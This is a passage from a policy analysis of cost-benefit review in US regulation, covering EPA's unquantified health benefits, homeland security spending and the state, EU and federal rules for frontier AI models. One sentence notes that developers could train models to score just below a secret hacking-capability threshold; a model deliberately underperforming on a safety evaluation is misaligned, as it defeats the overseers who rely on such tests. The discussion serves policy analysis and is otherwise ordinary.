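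Others think the courts will demand more. A post on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment argues that *Michigan* also requires full attention to benefits and rules out one-sided methods. In March 2026 health groups and a coalition of states challenged the repeal of mercury limits in the D.C. Circuit. The National Law Review suggests that judges may ask why the EPA gave full weight to industry's savings but left health benefits unquantified, when it already had accepted tools for estimating them. Even the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles*, which argues that the EPA used to exaggerate these benefits, says the agency cannot leave them out altogether.

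Holmstead is right that *Michigan* left the method open. But the EPA is in a weaker position than the CFTC was, because it has figures and chose not to use them. Doubts about a figure are usually a reason to publish a range, as the D.C. Circuit told the SEC in 2005. The EPA's best replies are that the SEC cases involved a special statutory duty and that judges should defer to the EPA's view of the science.

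### How closely judges should look

Most scholars who have written about *Business Roundtable* think the court went too far. Masur and Posner (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role*, defend it, along with the Fifth Circuit's 1991 decision striking down limits on asbestos products. They accept that agencies know more than judges, but think officials may be biased towards their own ideology or their political superiors. With numbers, a generalist can check a specialist's work, just as a chief executive who is not a chemist can review a division's forecast for a new drug. A regulator who says only that pollution is harmful and that less harm is better could justify any pollution rule.

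They also argue that strict review restrains deregulation. A president can repeal a rule only by issuing another, and if the original rule did more good than harm, a demanding court would find that repealing it does more harm than good. They would still let agencies make judgement calls, and they accept that quantification is sometimes impossible or pointless.

Sunstein favours cost-benefit analysis but doubts that this means courts should police it. Litigation and preparing for it take time, judges may misunderstand technical questions, and he expects a panel of three Republican appointees to be more sympathetic to an industry challenge than a panel of three Democratic appointees. He suggests that judicial review might itself fail a cost-benefit test. Masur and Posner reply that judges as a group are more politically mixed than the leaders of an agency, and that presidents cannot fire judges.

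Strict review may also favour the side whose effects are easier to count. Companies can document their compliance costs, while a regulator may have to argue from crises or frauds that did not happen. Trade groups can also afford to submit evidence or proposed methods that the agency then has to answer, as the Chamber of Commerce did in both SEC cases. Publishing more analysis can be risky too, because a serious flaw in analysis the agency relies on can make the rule unlawful. *Rational Boundaries for SEC Cost-Benefit Analysis* says the SEC's decision, decades ago, to volunteer for such analysis looks in retrospect like "a suicide mission".

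This worry is justified when judges treat an unquantified benefit as unproven, as the merger decision nearly does. It applies less to *Business Roundtable*, where the SEC could have estimated the missing cost from records of past contests. The duty to answer proposed methods can also help those who want stronger rules. If a health charity can afford the research, it can submit a sound way of pricing asthma attacks that the agency must answer, as the Chamber of Commerce did with its own proposed methods.

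## How missing numbers have distorted rules

When officials have a figure for a rule's cost and only a description of its benefit, they may treat the benefit as zero. They may also let an unmeasured benefit justify almost any cost. In the United States, the first mistake is best documented in environmental rules and the second in counterterrorism. Officials also have some choice over which effects to price, so they can bias a comparison without changing any of its figures.

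### Benefits that count as zero

*The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (Sinden, 2019) examines how often the EPA leaves out benefits that matter. Sinden chose the EPA because many people regard it as the federal agency most skilled at cost-benefit analysis. She started with 52 major rules that the White House finished reviewing between October 2002 and September 2015, then dropped two that the EPA wrote jointly with other agencies, one that it never finalized, and four that loosened existing requirements.

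None of the remaining 45 analyses had a complete estimate of benefits. In 36 of them, or 80 percent, the EPA left out benefits that it described as important, significant or substantial, although in nine of those it hedged with words such as "potentially". It attributed these omissions to missing data, inadequate methods, and a lack of time or money, which came up in more than two-thirds of the analyses. It never argued that a benefit was priceless.

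The benefits that the EPA did price came mostly from one pollutant, particulate matter, the fine soot and dust that people breathe in:

- Of 33 analyses for air pollution rules, 15 priced only the health benefits of reducing particles. In four more, particles accounted for at least 99 percent of the monetized benefits.
- Fifteen of the rules were aimed at toxic air pollutants such as benzene, formaldehyde and arsenic. In 13 of them, the EPA put no value on reducing any of these toxins.
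- Only seven of the 45 analyses had any figure for benefits to ecosystems, and three did not mention ecosystems at all.

The European record looked similar in its early years. Sinden cites a review of the European Commission's first 70 impact assessments, which found that officials had put a monetary value on any benefits in only 28 percent of them.

Her 80 percent figure measures how often the EPA left out benefits it considered important, not how large those benefits were. An agency also has a reason to call its own rule's benefits important. In 30 of the 45 cases, the monetized benefits already exceeded the costs, so counting the missing benefits could not have changed that result.

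The unquantified benefits could still have changed how strict the rule was. Suppose a weak limit costs $100 million and has $150 million in monetized benefits, while a strict one costs $200 million and has $230 million. The weak limit has higher net benefits, $50 million against $30 million. If healthier rivers are worth another $20 million under the weak limit and $60 million under the strict one, the strict limit has higher net benefits, $90 million against $70 million. An analyst who has no figure for rivers will recommend the wrong limit, even though the benefits of both exceed their costs.

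In the other 15 cases, costs exceeded monetized benefits or might have. The EPA called the missing benefits important in eight of these cases but calculated a breakeven threshold for only three of them.

The new arsenic limit for drinking water, one of Sunstein's examples against strong precaution, was a close case of this kind. The EPA put its cost at about $206 million a year and its monetized benefits at $140 million to $198 million. As Sinden recounts, Sunstein found that the monetized benefits covered only two of the seven cancers associated with arsenic. They also left out possible damage to the heart, lungs, nerves and immune system. The limit would break even if these omitted effects were worth between $8 million and $66 million a year, a small amount for five kinds of cancer. The Bush administration suspended the new limit in March 2001, then kept it after further review.

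The EPA priced only one effect of mercury from power plants, the loss of intelligence in children, and it counted only part of that. The harm arises when mothers eat contaminated fish during pregnancy, but the EPA's 2005 analysis counted only fish caught for recreation in inland waters, which made the affected population in its estimate 15 times smaller. The EPA also reduced the benefit because children with lower intelligence spend fewer years in school and so cost less to educate. A study from the same year, which Sinden cites, valued the effect on intelligence at $194 million to $288 million a year and the effect on heart disease, which the EPA's totals left out, at $3.3 billion to $4.9 billion. The heart disease estimate is very uncertain, and it is far higher than Masur and Posner's guess of $50 million for the later rule, which rests on different assumptions.

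This omission later helped undermine the rule. In 2020, under President Trump, the EPA withdrew its finding that regulating these emissions was "appropriate and necessary". It argued that reductions in particles should not count because the rule was aimed at mercury and other toxins. That left a benefit of $4 million to $6 million a year against a cost of at least $7.4 billion. The emission limits stayed in force, and the EPA restored the finding in 2023.

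Researchers and officials also count missing figures as zero when they add up results. The EPA's guidelines tell analysts to calculate a rule's net benefits even if they could not monetize important effects. Sinden criticizes Hahn and co-author Paul Tetlock for judging that 14 of 95 major rules would probably fail a cost-benefit test, even though nobody had established how much the unmonetized benefits of those rules were worth.

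### What the White House counted

People can also misread the official statistics on missing numbers. OMB's *Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulations* (2025) shows that, of 30 major rules in fiscal year 2023, agencies monetized both costs and benefits for 19, only costs for ten, and only benefits for one. The GW Regulatory Studies Center combines the last two groups when it says that 36.7 percent of major rules "did not quantify either costs or benefits." That sounds as though those 11 rules had no figures at all, but each had a figure for one side. OMB's categories record whether agencies put effects into money, so some of the 11 may also have included numbers of deaths or injuries without a dollar value.

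Rules with no estimate of either kind are not among the 30. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Digesting the Federal Government’s Annual Report on the Benefits and Costs* (2025) counts six such rules in the draft of the same report.

In 2023, rules with only cost figures outnumbered rules with only benefit figures by ten to one. The imbalance was larger in fiscal years 2020 to 2022, for which OMB (2023) reported 58 rules with only cost figures, three with only benefit figures, and 31 with both. The share of rules with both rose from about a third in those years to nearly two-thirds in 2023, though three years of pandemic rules may be a poor baseline.

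OMB's headline total for 2023 covers only the 19 rules with estimates of both benefits and costs. OMB estimates their benefits at $30.7 billion to $49.0 billion a year and their costs at $9.6 billion to $11.9 billion, in 2001 dollars. OMB warns readers that the total leaves out other rules, but anyone who quotes it as the effect of federal regulation treats those rules' costs and benefits as zero.

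### Security at any price

A programme can also escape scrutiny when its benefits have not been quantified. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, American governments greatly increased spending on domestic security. Few officials asked what the extra protection was worth, and most of the money came through budgets, which do not need a regulatory impact analysis. In 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found that none of the Department of Homeland Security's risk analysis methods was yet good enough to support its decisions, except those for natural disasters.

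The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart tried to supply the missing comparison in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011). They estimated that homeland security spending had risen by about $75 billion a year. The benefit of that spending is the number of attacks that would otherwise occur, times the loss from each attack, times the share of that loss that the new measures prevent. They assumed that the security in place before 2001 would have prevented half of the losses and that the new measures prevented another 45 percent, which they considered generous to the government.

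They then solved for the number of attacks. For an attack like the attempted car bombing of Times Square in 2010, which they thought might have caused $100 million in losses, the calculation is:

$75 billion / (0.45 × $100 million) ≈ 1,667 attacks a year

That is more than four a day, which the two authors took as evidence that the spending was excessive. The figure is striking partly because they chose a small attack. The same formula gives very different results for larger ones:

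| Loss from one attack | Attacks needed for the spending to break even |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| $5 billion | 33 a year |
| $200 billion (roughly September 11) | one every 14 months |
| $5 trillion (a nuclear attack on a city, for example) | one every 30 years |

The first three rows support the authors' conclusion, since attacks had come nowhere near those rates before 2001, when security was much weaker. The last row is harder to dismiss, because someone who thinks terrorists would otherwise destroy a city once in 30 years could defend the whole budget. But that person would also have to believe that the new spending prevents 45 percent of such losses, and screening airline passengers does little to stop a nuclear weapon arriving by sea.

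Mueller and Stewart's formula already allows for deterrence, one possible defence of the spending, because it counts an averted attack the same way whatever averted it. Mueller and Stewart also studied the plots that American authorities had uncovered since 2001 and found most of the plotters inept. That evidence is useful but incomplete, because security measures may have deterred more competent people. Defenders can also argue that visible security reassures the public and keeps people flying. That would be a real benefit, but polls showed that Americans' fear of terrorism had fallen little in the years after 2001, despite the spending.

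The method is more useful for comparing individual measures. In a 2008 assessment of aviation security, Mueller and Stewart supposed that the measures added since 2001 saved 300 lives a year between them, as if they prevented a repeat of September 11 once a decade. They credited stronger cockpit doors with a sixth of the reduction in risk and armed air marshals with a sixtieth:

- Doors: $40 million / 50 lives = $800,000 per life saved
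- Marshals: $900 million / 5 lives = $180 million per life saved

The shares are Mueller and Stewart's judgements, and nobody has tested them in practice. But the conclusion about marshals would hold even if the shares were far off. At the Department of Transportation's current $14.2 million per life, marshals would have to save about 63 lives a year to be worth their cost, almost 13 times the assumed number. The doors would be worth their cost even if they saved only three lives a year. An administration that says only that both measures prevent terrorism has no reason to prefer the doors.

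According to Sinden, the law professor Lisa Heinzerling argues that the White House has applied a double standard, with OIRA using breakeven analysis to relax the cost-benefit test for rules on terrorism and transport safety, but rarely for environmental rules. Her argument is consistent with the EPA's infrequent use of the method and with the breakeven examples that Sunstein collected, many of which concern terrorism. These counts do not show whether OIRA or the EPA was responsible, since agencies write the analyses and the EPA could have included more breakeven thresholds itself.

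### Deciding what to count

An agency can make a rule look worse by declaring that it can no longer put a dollar value on a benefit. In 2017 the EPA prepared to repeal an Obama-era rule on which wetlands and streams federal law protects. It began treating benefits it had previously quantified as impossible to quantify, which cut the total monetized benefits by 85 to 90 percent, according to Sinden. Those benefits had exceeded the costs and now fell below them.

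In January 2026, the EPA applied the same approach to the most valuable benefit in federal regulation when it decided to stop putting a dollar value on reductions in fine particles and ozone. It announced the decision in its analysis for a rule on new gas turbines, which power plants and pipelines use. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which react in the air to form these pollutants, and both can cause serious illness. EPA (2026) promised to keep reporting emissions in tons and to return to monetary values when it was confident enough in the models.

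The agency mainly complained that earlier analyses gave a "false sense of precision" by using single best estimates. It especially objected to a shortcut that applies one national value to every ton of pollution, although a ton does more harm in a crowded valley than on an empty plain. It also argued that health effects become harder to establish as the air gets cleaner, and proposed to examine whether it should count benefits in places that already meet national standards.

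The EPA still estimated the costs in dollars. The rule tightens limits for some turbines, which the EPA estimated would cost $19.4 million over eight years, using a 3 percent discount rate. It loosens limits for some large, efficient turbines, which would save their owners $53.2 million to $106.4 million, mostly in fuel. The EPA therefore reported net savings of $33.8 million to $87.0 million.

The agency was willing to use doubtful figures for costs. It had no data on what better combustion controls would cost for smaller turbines, so it substituted the cost of a different technology and acknowledged that the result was probably too high. It discussed uncertainty in the costs in one short paragraph, plus some remarks on how many turbines companies would build.

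The EPA's own emissions figures do not show whether the rule makes the air cleaner. Its yearly estimates to 2032 add up to about 1,750 tons of nitrogen oxides prevented by the stricter limits and between 990 and 1,970 tons added by the looser ones. The net effect is between 765 tons less pollution and 220 tons more.

The periods also differ. For each efficient turbine built by 2032, the EPA counted 30 years of fuel savings, but its emissions table stops in 2032. Its figures still allow a rough breakeven calculation. In the case with the most construction, the efficient turbines built in one year save $20.8 million over their lifetimes, after their higher purchase price, and emit 94 extra tons a year. Discounted over 30 years at 3 percent, those emissions are equivalent to about 1,840 tons today:

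$20.8 million / 1,840 tons ≈ $11,300 per ton

The looser limit is worth having only if a ton of nitrogen oxides does less than about $11,300 of harm. The EPA used to publish dollar estimates of the harm per ton, which readers could have compared with this threshold, but the turbine analysis doesn't include any.

The EPA had proposed stronger limits in November 2024, under President Biden, with a full regulatory impact analysis. It issued the final rule with an "economic impact analysis", a type of document that usually has no section estimating net benefits. The final rule will also cut nitrogen oxides by much less than the proposed one, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines*. Because the final analysis gives no values for health, readers cannot tell from it how much that change costs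 the public.

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) answer the agency point by point in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, written for Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. Bryan Hubbell has a stake in the dispute, because he led the EPA team that developed its software for estimating health benefits. But much of the reply concerns documented facts. The EPA has published confidence ranges for decades. For deaths from particles, it gave separate estimates from two major studies and told readers not to average them. Following a 2002 recommendation from the National Academies, it also formally questioned experts about the link between particles and early death, and used the results in dozens of analyses.

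The economists Hubbell and Krupnick point out that a national air quality standard is a policy decision about acceptable risk, and that harm continues below it. Successive scientific panels have supported the view that each reduction in particles prevents some deaths, with no safe threshold. Hubbell and Krupnick accept that the evidence is weaker at concentrations below about 8 micrograms per cubic metre. The EPA used to show how much of the estimated benefit came from each range of concentrations, so sceptical readers could subtract the part they doubted.

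The EPA's complaint has some merit as a criticism of how the agency has promoted its own rules. When it tightened the standard for fine particles in 2024, it promised in a press release up to 4,500 fewer early deaths, up to $46 billion in net benefits, and as much as $77 in health benefits for each dollar of cost. These figures were the top ends of ranges, and the EPA used them to promote a standard that it had to set without considering cost. A national value per ton is also crude for a rule that affects a few dozen turbines. But Legal Planet's *Is This the End of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2026) suggests less radical remedies, such as giving a range of estimates, which would also suit the costs.

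Sinden's results show that if the EPA had applied this decision to the 33 air pollution analyses in her sample, 15 would have lost all their monetized benefits and another four would have lost at least 99 percent. The EPA had not put figures on most of the rules' other benefits because it had relied on the benefits of reducing particles to make up the total.

The practice has spread to other pollutants. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) describes a proposal to relax controls on plants that sterilize commercial products with ethylene oxide, which causes cancer. The EPA estimated the industry's savings but not the harm from greater exposure. It also finalized weaker limits for municipal waste incinerators than it had proposed in 2024, without estimating the forgone health benefits.

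Critics disagree about how new this is. During President Trump's first term, the EPA left particle benefits out of some analyses and the global effects of greenhouse gases out of the main estimates in others. Revesz, quoted in the New York Law Journal (2026), considers the second term's policy much more sweeping. Some objections have come from people who do not support strict rules. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* warns that without such figures, health will become less prominent in any evaluation of policy.

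Some critics also allege a motive. One told Bloomberg Law that the fossil fuel industry and the first Trump administration had spent years looking for ways to keep the benefits of reducing particles out of public view. The documents show what the EPA stopped counting and that it kept estimating costs in dollars, but they cannot show why. No one has yet measured how much weaker later rules are as a result. The lawsuits over the repeal of mercury limits may reveal more of the agency's reasoning.

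There is better evidence that counting only costs or only benefits can reverse a conclusion. During the first Trump term, researchers at Resources for the Future examined several rules the administration was considering repealing. Hubbell and Krupnick give the example of a 2016 rule on emissions from oil and gas wells. Repeal looked worthwhile when the researchers counted only the industry's savings, but it looked harmful to society overall when they also counted the rule's benefits.

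### Analysis written after the decision

Many of these choices matter less if officials have already decided on a policy. An agency may pick one for legal or political reasons and then ask its economists for an analysis that supports it. The economists then have little reason or time to look for a number that would count against the policy.

People who have worked inside agencies describe this as common. Richard Williams, a former economist at the Food and Drug Administration, interviewed economists in health and safety agencies for a 2008 paper, and some described pressure to make their analyses support decisions others had already made. In a 2017 article, the public policy scholars Christopher Carrigan and Stuart Shapiro argued that agencies often analyse costs and benefits too late to affect the choice. Interviews are good evidence that the practice exists, but not of what share of rules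 it affects, because economists who feel ignored may be more willing to talk.

The analyses themselves provide some indirect evidence that they were done after the EPA had chosen a rule. In 18 of Sinden's 45 cases, the agency estimated costs and benefits only for the rule it was issuing, and in another 14 it examined just two or three options. An analysis of a single option can show whether that option is better than doing nothing, but it cannot have helped anyone choose between a strict limit and a weak one. These counts do not prove that the analysis came last, because staff may have compared other options earlier and left them out of the final document, or a statute may have ruled them out.

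In another test, Shapiro and John Morrall scored the analyses of 109 federal rules from 2000 to 2009 on six questions, such as whether the agency had considered alternatives, and compared the scores with the rules' net benefits. If good analysis improved decisions, rules with higher scores should have had larger net benefits, but Shapiro and Morrall found little connection. Sinden objects that their figures for net benefits left out everything the agencies had not monetized. Her objection is strong, because those omissions could hide a real effect. The analysis may have come too late to affect the rules, or it may have improved them in ways the figures missed.

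Sometimes an agency says openly that the analysis did not influence its decision, as the EPA did in the mercury case it lost in 2015. In the turbine rule, the EPA stopped monetizing health benefits and said it would later investigate its earlier methods and seek peer review of new ones.

Analysis done after a decision has been made can favour regulation as easily as deregulation. An official who wants a rule can describe its burden on small firms without quantifying it, and one who wants a repeal can do the same with its effect on asthma. OMB's counts suggest that agencies leave benefits unquantified far more often than costs. But those counts include rules that the agencies wanted to issue, so a missing benefit figure does not by itself show hostility to a rule. Often the agency had no data and saw no need to collect any for a decision it had already made.

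Carrigan and Shapiro want agencies to do simpler analyses earlier, comparing several options with rough figures while officials are still undecided. These estimates would be less exact than those in a long final analysis and easier for opponents to attack, but they could still change the decision. Staff would also learn from them which missing numbers were worth the time and money to find.

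## How frontier AI rules have been made and justified so far

By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had all passed laws on the most capable AI models, and the US government had set up a voluntary scheme for testing them. No official body appears to have published a full cost-benefit analysis of any of these measures. The closest equivalents are a European assessment that officials finished before anyone drafted the duties for frontier models, and a short estimate of paperwork for a US rule that never took effect.

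### Three state laws

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315, which is based on the other two laws but adds requirements, according to KPMG (2026). All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state.

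The laws differ in some details, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Evaluation by outsiders | Optional, but developers must say whether they used it | As in California | Compulsory |
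| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

The main duties in the California and New York laws apply to companies that have at least $500 million in annual revenue and train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above that computing threshold, from OpenAI and xAI. The true number is probably higher, because developers often keep secret how much computation they use in training.

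Lawmakers set the threshold for a catastrophe at about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The two figures are roughly consistent, since 50 deaths come to $710 million at the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life. But nobody officially estimated how likely such an event is, or how much the laws would reduce that likelihood.

Legislatures did not have to analyse the costs and benefits of frontier AI rules, because that duty falls on agencies. State legislators usually see an estimate of what a bill will cost the state's budget, but the estimate leaves out what developers will spend and what the public will gain.

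The strictness of the laws depended instead on bargaining. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and imposed duties on operators of computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He then commissioned an expert report, which in June 2025 recommended transparency, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. Drafts of both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation at some stage, but legislators removed the requirement, in New York after fierce opposition. CSIS concludes that the most demanding proposals failed, while those that mirror industry practice became law.

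Bargaining gives legislators some information about costs, because companies have a strong incentive to report them, but it is a poor way to learn about benefits spread thinly across the public. An impact analysis would have separately examined the change from optional to compulsory evaluation, the main difference between Illinois and the other two states.

The cost of these laws also depends on what developers would have done anyway. According to Brookings, much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. If they do follow them, the law adds little cost and little safety. CSIS cites evidence that practice falls short of the claims. A 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harms such as bioterrorism. A law that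 led the other four to test could have considerable costs and benefits.

In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. His qualitative argument is reasonable, since disclosure is fairly cheap and could supply some of the data that a later cost-benefit analysis would need. But a published framework only shows what a company intends to do, so it isn't evidence that the company's safeguards work.

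### A European assessment of other duties

American state bills on AI in 2025 mostly dealt with one or two kinds of harm at a time, as Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, point out, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 is comprehensive. All providers of general-purpose models must supply technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, have four further duties:

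- evaluate the model
- assess and reduce its risks
- report serious incidents
- protect it with adequate cybersecurity.

The European AI Office can extend these duties to smaller models that it considers dangerous. A voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. Companies that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for damage to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must use outside evaluators unless the model resembles one already accepted as safe or they cannot find suitable experts.

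The European Commission published an impact assessment with its original proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board had rejected a first draft in December 2020. For a high-risk AI system worth about €170,000, the Commission estimated that the supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. Together these costs equal 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. Organizations using such a system would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Commission described the benefits for safety and fundamental rights mainly in words.

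We can learn almost nothing about frontier models from these figures. In 2021 "high-risk" meant systems for purposes such as hiring or credit scoring, and the proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models. The Parliament and the member states worked out those duties after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, at a stage when European institutions seldom assess the effects of their own changes. Scaling up the percentages would not work either, because the cost of testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon depends on the experts and experiments required and has little to do with the model's price.

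The Code of Practice then set many of the details that determine the cost, including when companies must pay for outside evaluators. It did not need its own impact assessment because signing it is voluntary.

### The Commerce Department's reporting proposal

The US Commerce Department came closest to issuing a binding federal rule on frontier developers. In September 2024, acting on an order from President Biden, it proposed that companies report every quarter on their largest models and computing clusters, including their security measures and safety test results.

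The department expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. If an hour of staff time costs $150, that is $750,000 a year, or $50,000 for each of 15 companies. This is far below the threshold for a full analysis. The department explained why the government needed the information, mainly for national defence, but did not estimate the dollar value of having it.

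The benefit of the reports would have been difficult to value, because it depends on whether officials would notice a danger in them and could do anything about it. The figure of 5,000 hours also leaves out some of the cost, such as the harm if hackers stole the reports.

President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

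The Trump administration reconsidered its hands-off approach in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered making review before release mandatory but settled for a voluntary scheme.

President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells security agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The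 order expressly does not authorize a mandatory licence for new models.

The agencies had until August 1 to work out the details with developers. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that a White House official said they met the deadline, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. By early December the administration had not published the result. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued in September. On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which describes the government's index of the records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release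 Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal.

Outsiders know about the framework mostly from leaks. People who attended or heard about White House briefings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their employees' access and log everyone who used it. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework had no public standard for reporting incidents, whereas the state and European laws require developers to report serious ones to the authorities.

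Nobody outside the process can tell whether officials weighed the costs of these terms, which could be large. If a new model would earn $10 million a day, a 30-day delay would hold back $300 million in revenue. Companies would earn much of that later and could use the month for other preparations. Even so, if the review were compulsory, the delay alone might make a full impact analysis necessary.

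The benefits are just as hard to judge from outside. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that developers can decline to take part and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no independent body can catch its mistakes. The article proposes using assessors from federally funded research centres, and argues that the added time and expense would be manageable because these centres already have the staff and secure facilities. That is plausible, but nobody has quantified the added time or expense either.

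### How voluntary the scheme is

On June 12, ten days after the order, the government barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. This effectively took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market until the company strengthened their security, according to Forlini (2026). OpenAI and Google worked with the government before releasing models in July.

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) claims that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The text of the order doesn't support this, because a developer may decline to take part and still release its model. But as the Brennan Center points out, developers know that declining could bring legal and financial backlash. After what happened to Anthropic in June, a cautious company might treat the 30 days as compulsory.

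If so, the government is getting much of the effect of a licensing rule without having to justify one. The 1993 order on cost-benefit analysis does not cover executive orders, voluntary frameworks or instructions to a single company.

General export controls on civilian goods fall under the 1993 order, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from the usual requirement to invite public comments and from court review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Both exemptions apply to the Commerce Department's rule of November 2026, which restricts remote access to advanced AI chips. A cloud company that thinks the department ignored its costs cannot ask a judge to strike the rule down as arbitrary, the way the Chamber of Commerce did with the rule on share buybacks.

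Officials have good reasons to keep some of this secret. A public test of hacking ability could show attackers what to look for, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. But officials could still publish an estimate of the cost of a 30-day delay without revealing anything about the test.

### Could cost-benefit review stop a federal rule?

A binding federal rule has become more likely since November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that AI will top the new Congress's agenda in January, although President Trump can veto its bills. If Congress told an agency to regulate frontier models, the rule would have to satisfy the agency's own economists, OIRA and probably the courts.

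As of mid-2024, the evidence suggested that cost-benefit analysis would rarely stop a frontier AI rule. Such analysis seldom determines what agencies decide. Hahn and Tetlock reviewed the evidence in 2008 and concluded that economic analysis had not had much impact on regulation.

OIRA seldom blocks rules outright. Susan Dudley, who ran the office under George W. Bush, reported in 2022 that agencies withdrew about 6 percent of rules during review and that OIRA formally returned fewer than 1 percent. Agencies can also revise and resubmit withdrawn rules. OIRA is part of the White House, so it has little reason to hold up a rule that the president wants. Its staff are more likely to ask for a weaker version, but they need a detailed analysis to show that a weaker version would be better. A few pages of general description give them little evidence for that. A thin analysis may therefore help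 a rule get through OIRA but make it easier to challenge in court.

Companies or states challenge most major rules, and about 30 percent of the rules that courts review fail. If 6 percent of rules failed at OIRA and 30 percent of the rest failed in court, about a third would fail overall (1 − 0.94 × 0.70 ≈ 0.34). Most of the court losses concern procedure or the agency's legal powers, so cost-benefit analysis accounts for only part of that third. Sunstein has suggested that even a $600 million rule to prevent a financial crisis could survive in court without a figure for its benefits. These averages leave out rules that agencies never proposed because they feared the review.

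Since then, courts have stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and the 2026 decision on merger forms shows that some judges now treat unproven benefits as a reason to rule that the agency lacked the power to act. Independent agencies have lost their exemption from OIRA review. Agencies must also identify ten rules for repeal and offset all new costs. This requirement is probably the biggest obstacle of these, because a large benefit does not help an agency meet it.

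That requirement does not apply to rules on national or homeland security. An administration that wanted to regulate frontier models would therefore have a strong incentive to present its rule as a security measure, which might also let it keep more of its reasoning secret.

Cost-benefit review is unlikely to stop a rule that the president supports and a recent statute clearly requires. The risk is greater for an agency that relies on an old statute with general wording, since a court might interpret the statute as requiring a cost-benefit test. The risk is greatest under a president who opposes the rule, but such a president has simpler ways to stop it.

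### No review of inaction

A president who wants no rule does not have to explain that choice in an impact analysis. In *Catastrophic Risk Review* (Institute for Law & AI, 2022), Livermore considers this the main weakness of the American system for catastrophic risks. OIRA and the courts examine the rules that agencies bring forward, but not what else the agencies could have done with their time.

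Agencies choose their projects under pressure from courts, Congress, the White House, interest groups and the latest emergency, and cost-benefit analysis has no formal part in the choice. Review would be enough if agencies always wanted to regulate too much, because it would remove the bad rules and leave the good ones, but Livermore calls this picture of agencies a caricature. He argues that catastrophes are more likely to follow from a failure to act than from a badly designed rule, so the most important decisions about them never get a cost-benefit analysis. He includes advanced AI among the risks that inaction makes worse.

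The Commerce Department's reporting rule is an example of the asymmetry. The department had to estimate the rule's burden and invite comments before adopting it, but could let it lapse without anyone estimating what the government would lose by not having the reports. If the department had finished the rule before January 2025, the next administration would have needed another rulemaking, with reasons, to repeal it.

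Livermore proposes that OIRA lead a regular review of catastrophic risks across the government. OIRA would invite public comments, look for measures whose benefits justify their costs, and recommend new rules, research funding or legislation. It has done something similar before. Under George W. Bush, Graham sent agencies "prompt letters" that urged them to consider particular actions, including some to address neglected risks. Under President Obama, Sunstein had agencies search their existing rules for ones worth revising, which led to substantial savings.

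Those precedents worked because the White House wanted them to work. An administration that opposed AI rules could run the review and conclude that nothing was worth doing, though it would at least have to publish its reasons. OIRA would also need more staff, as Livermore acknowledges.

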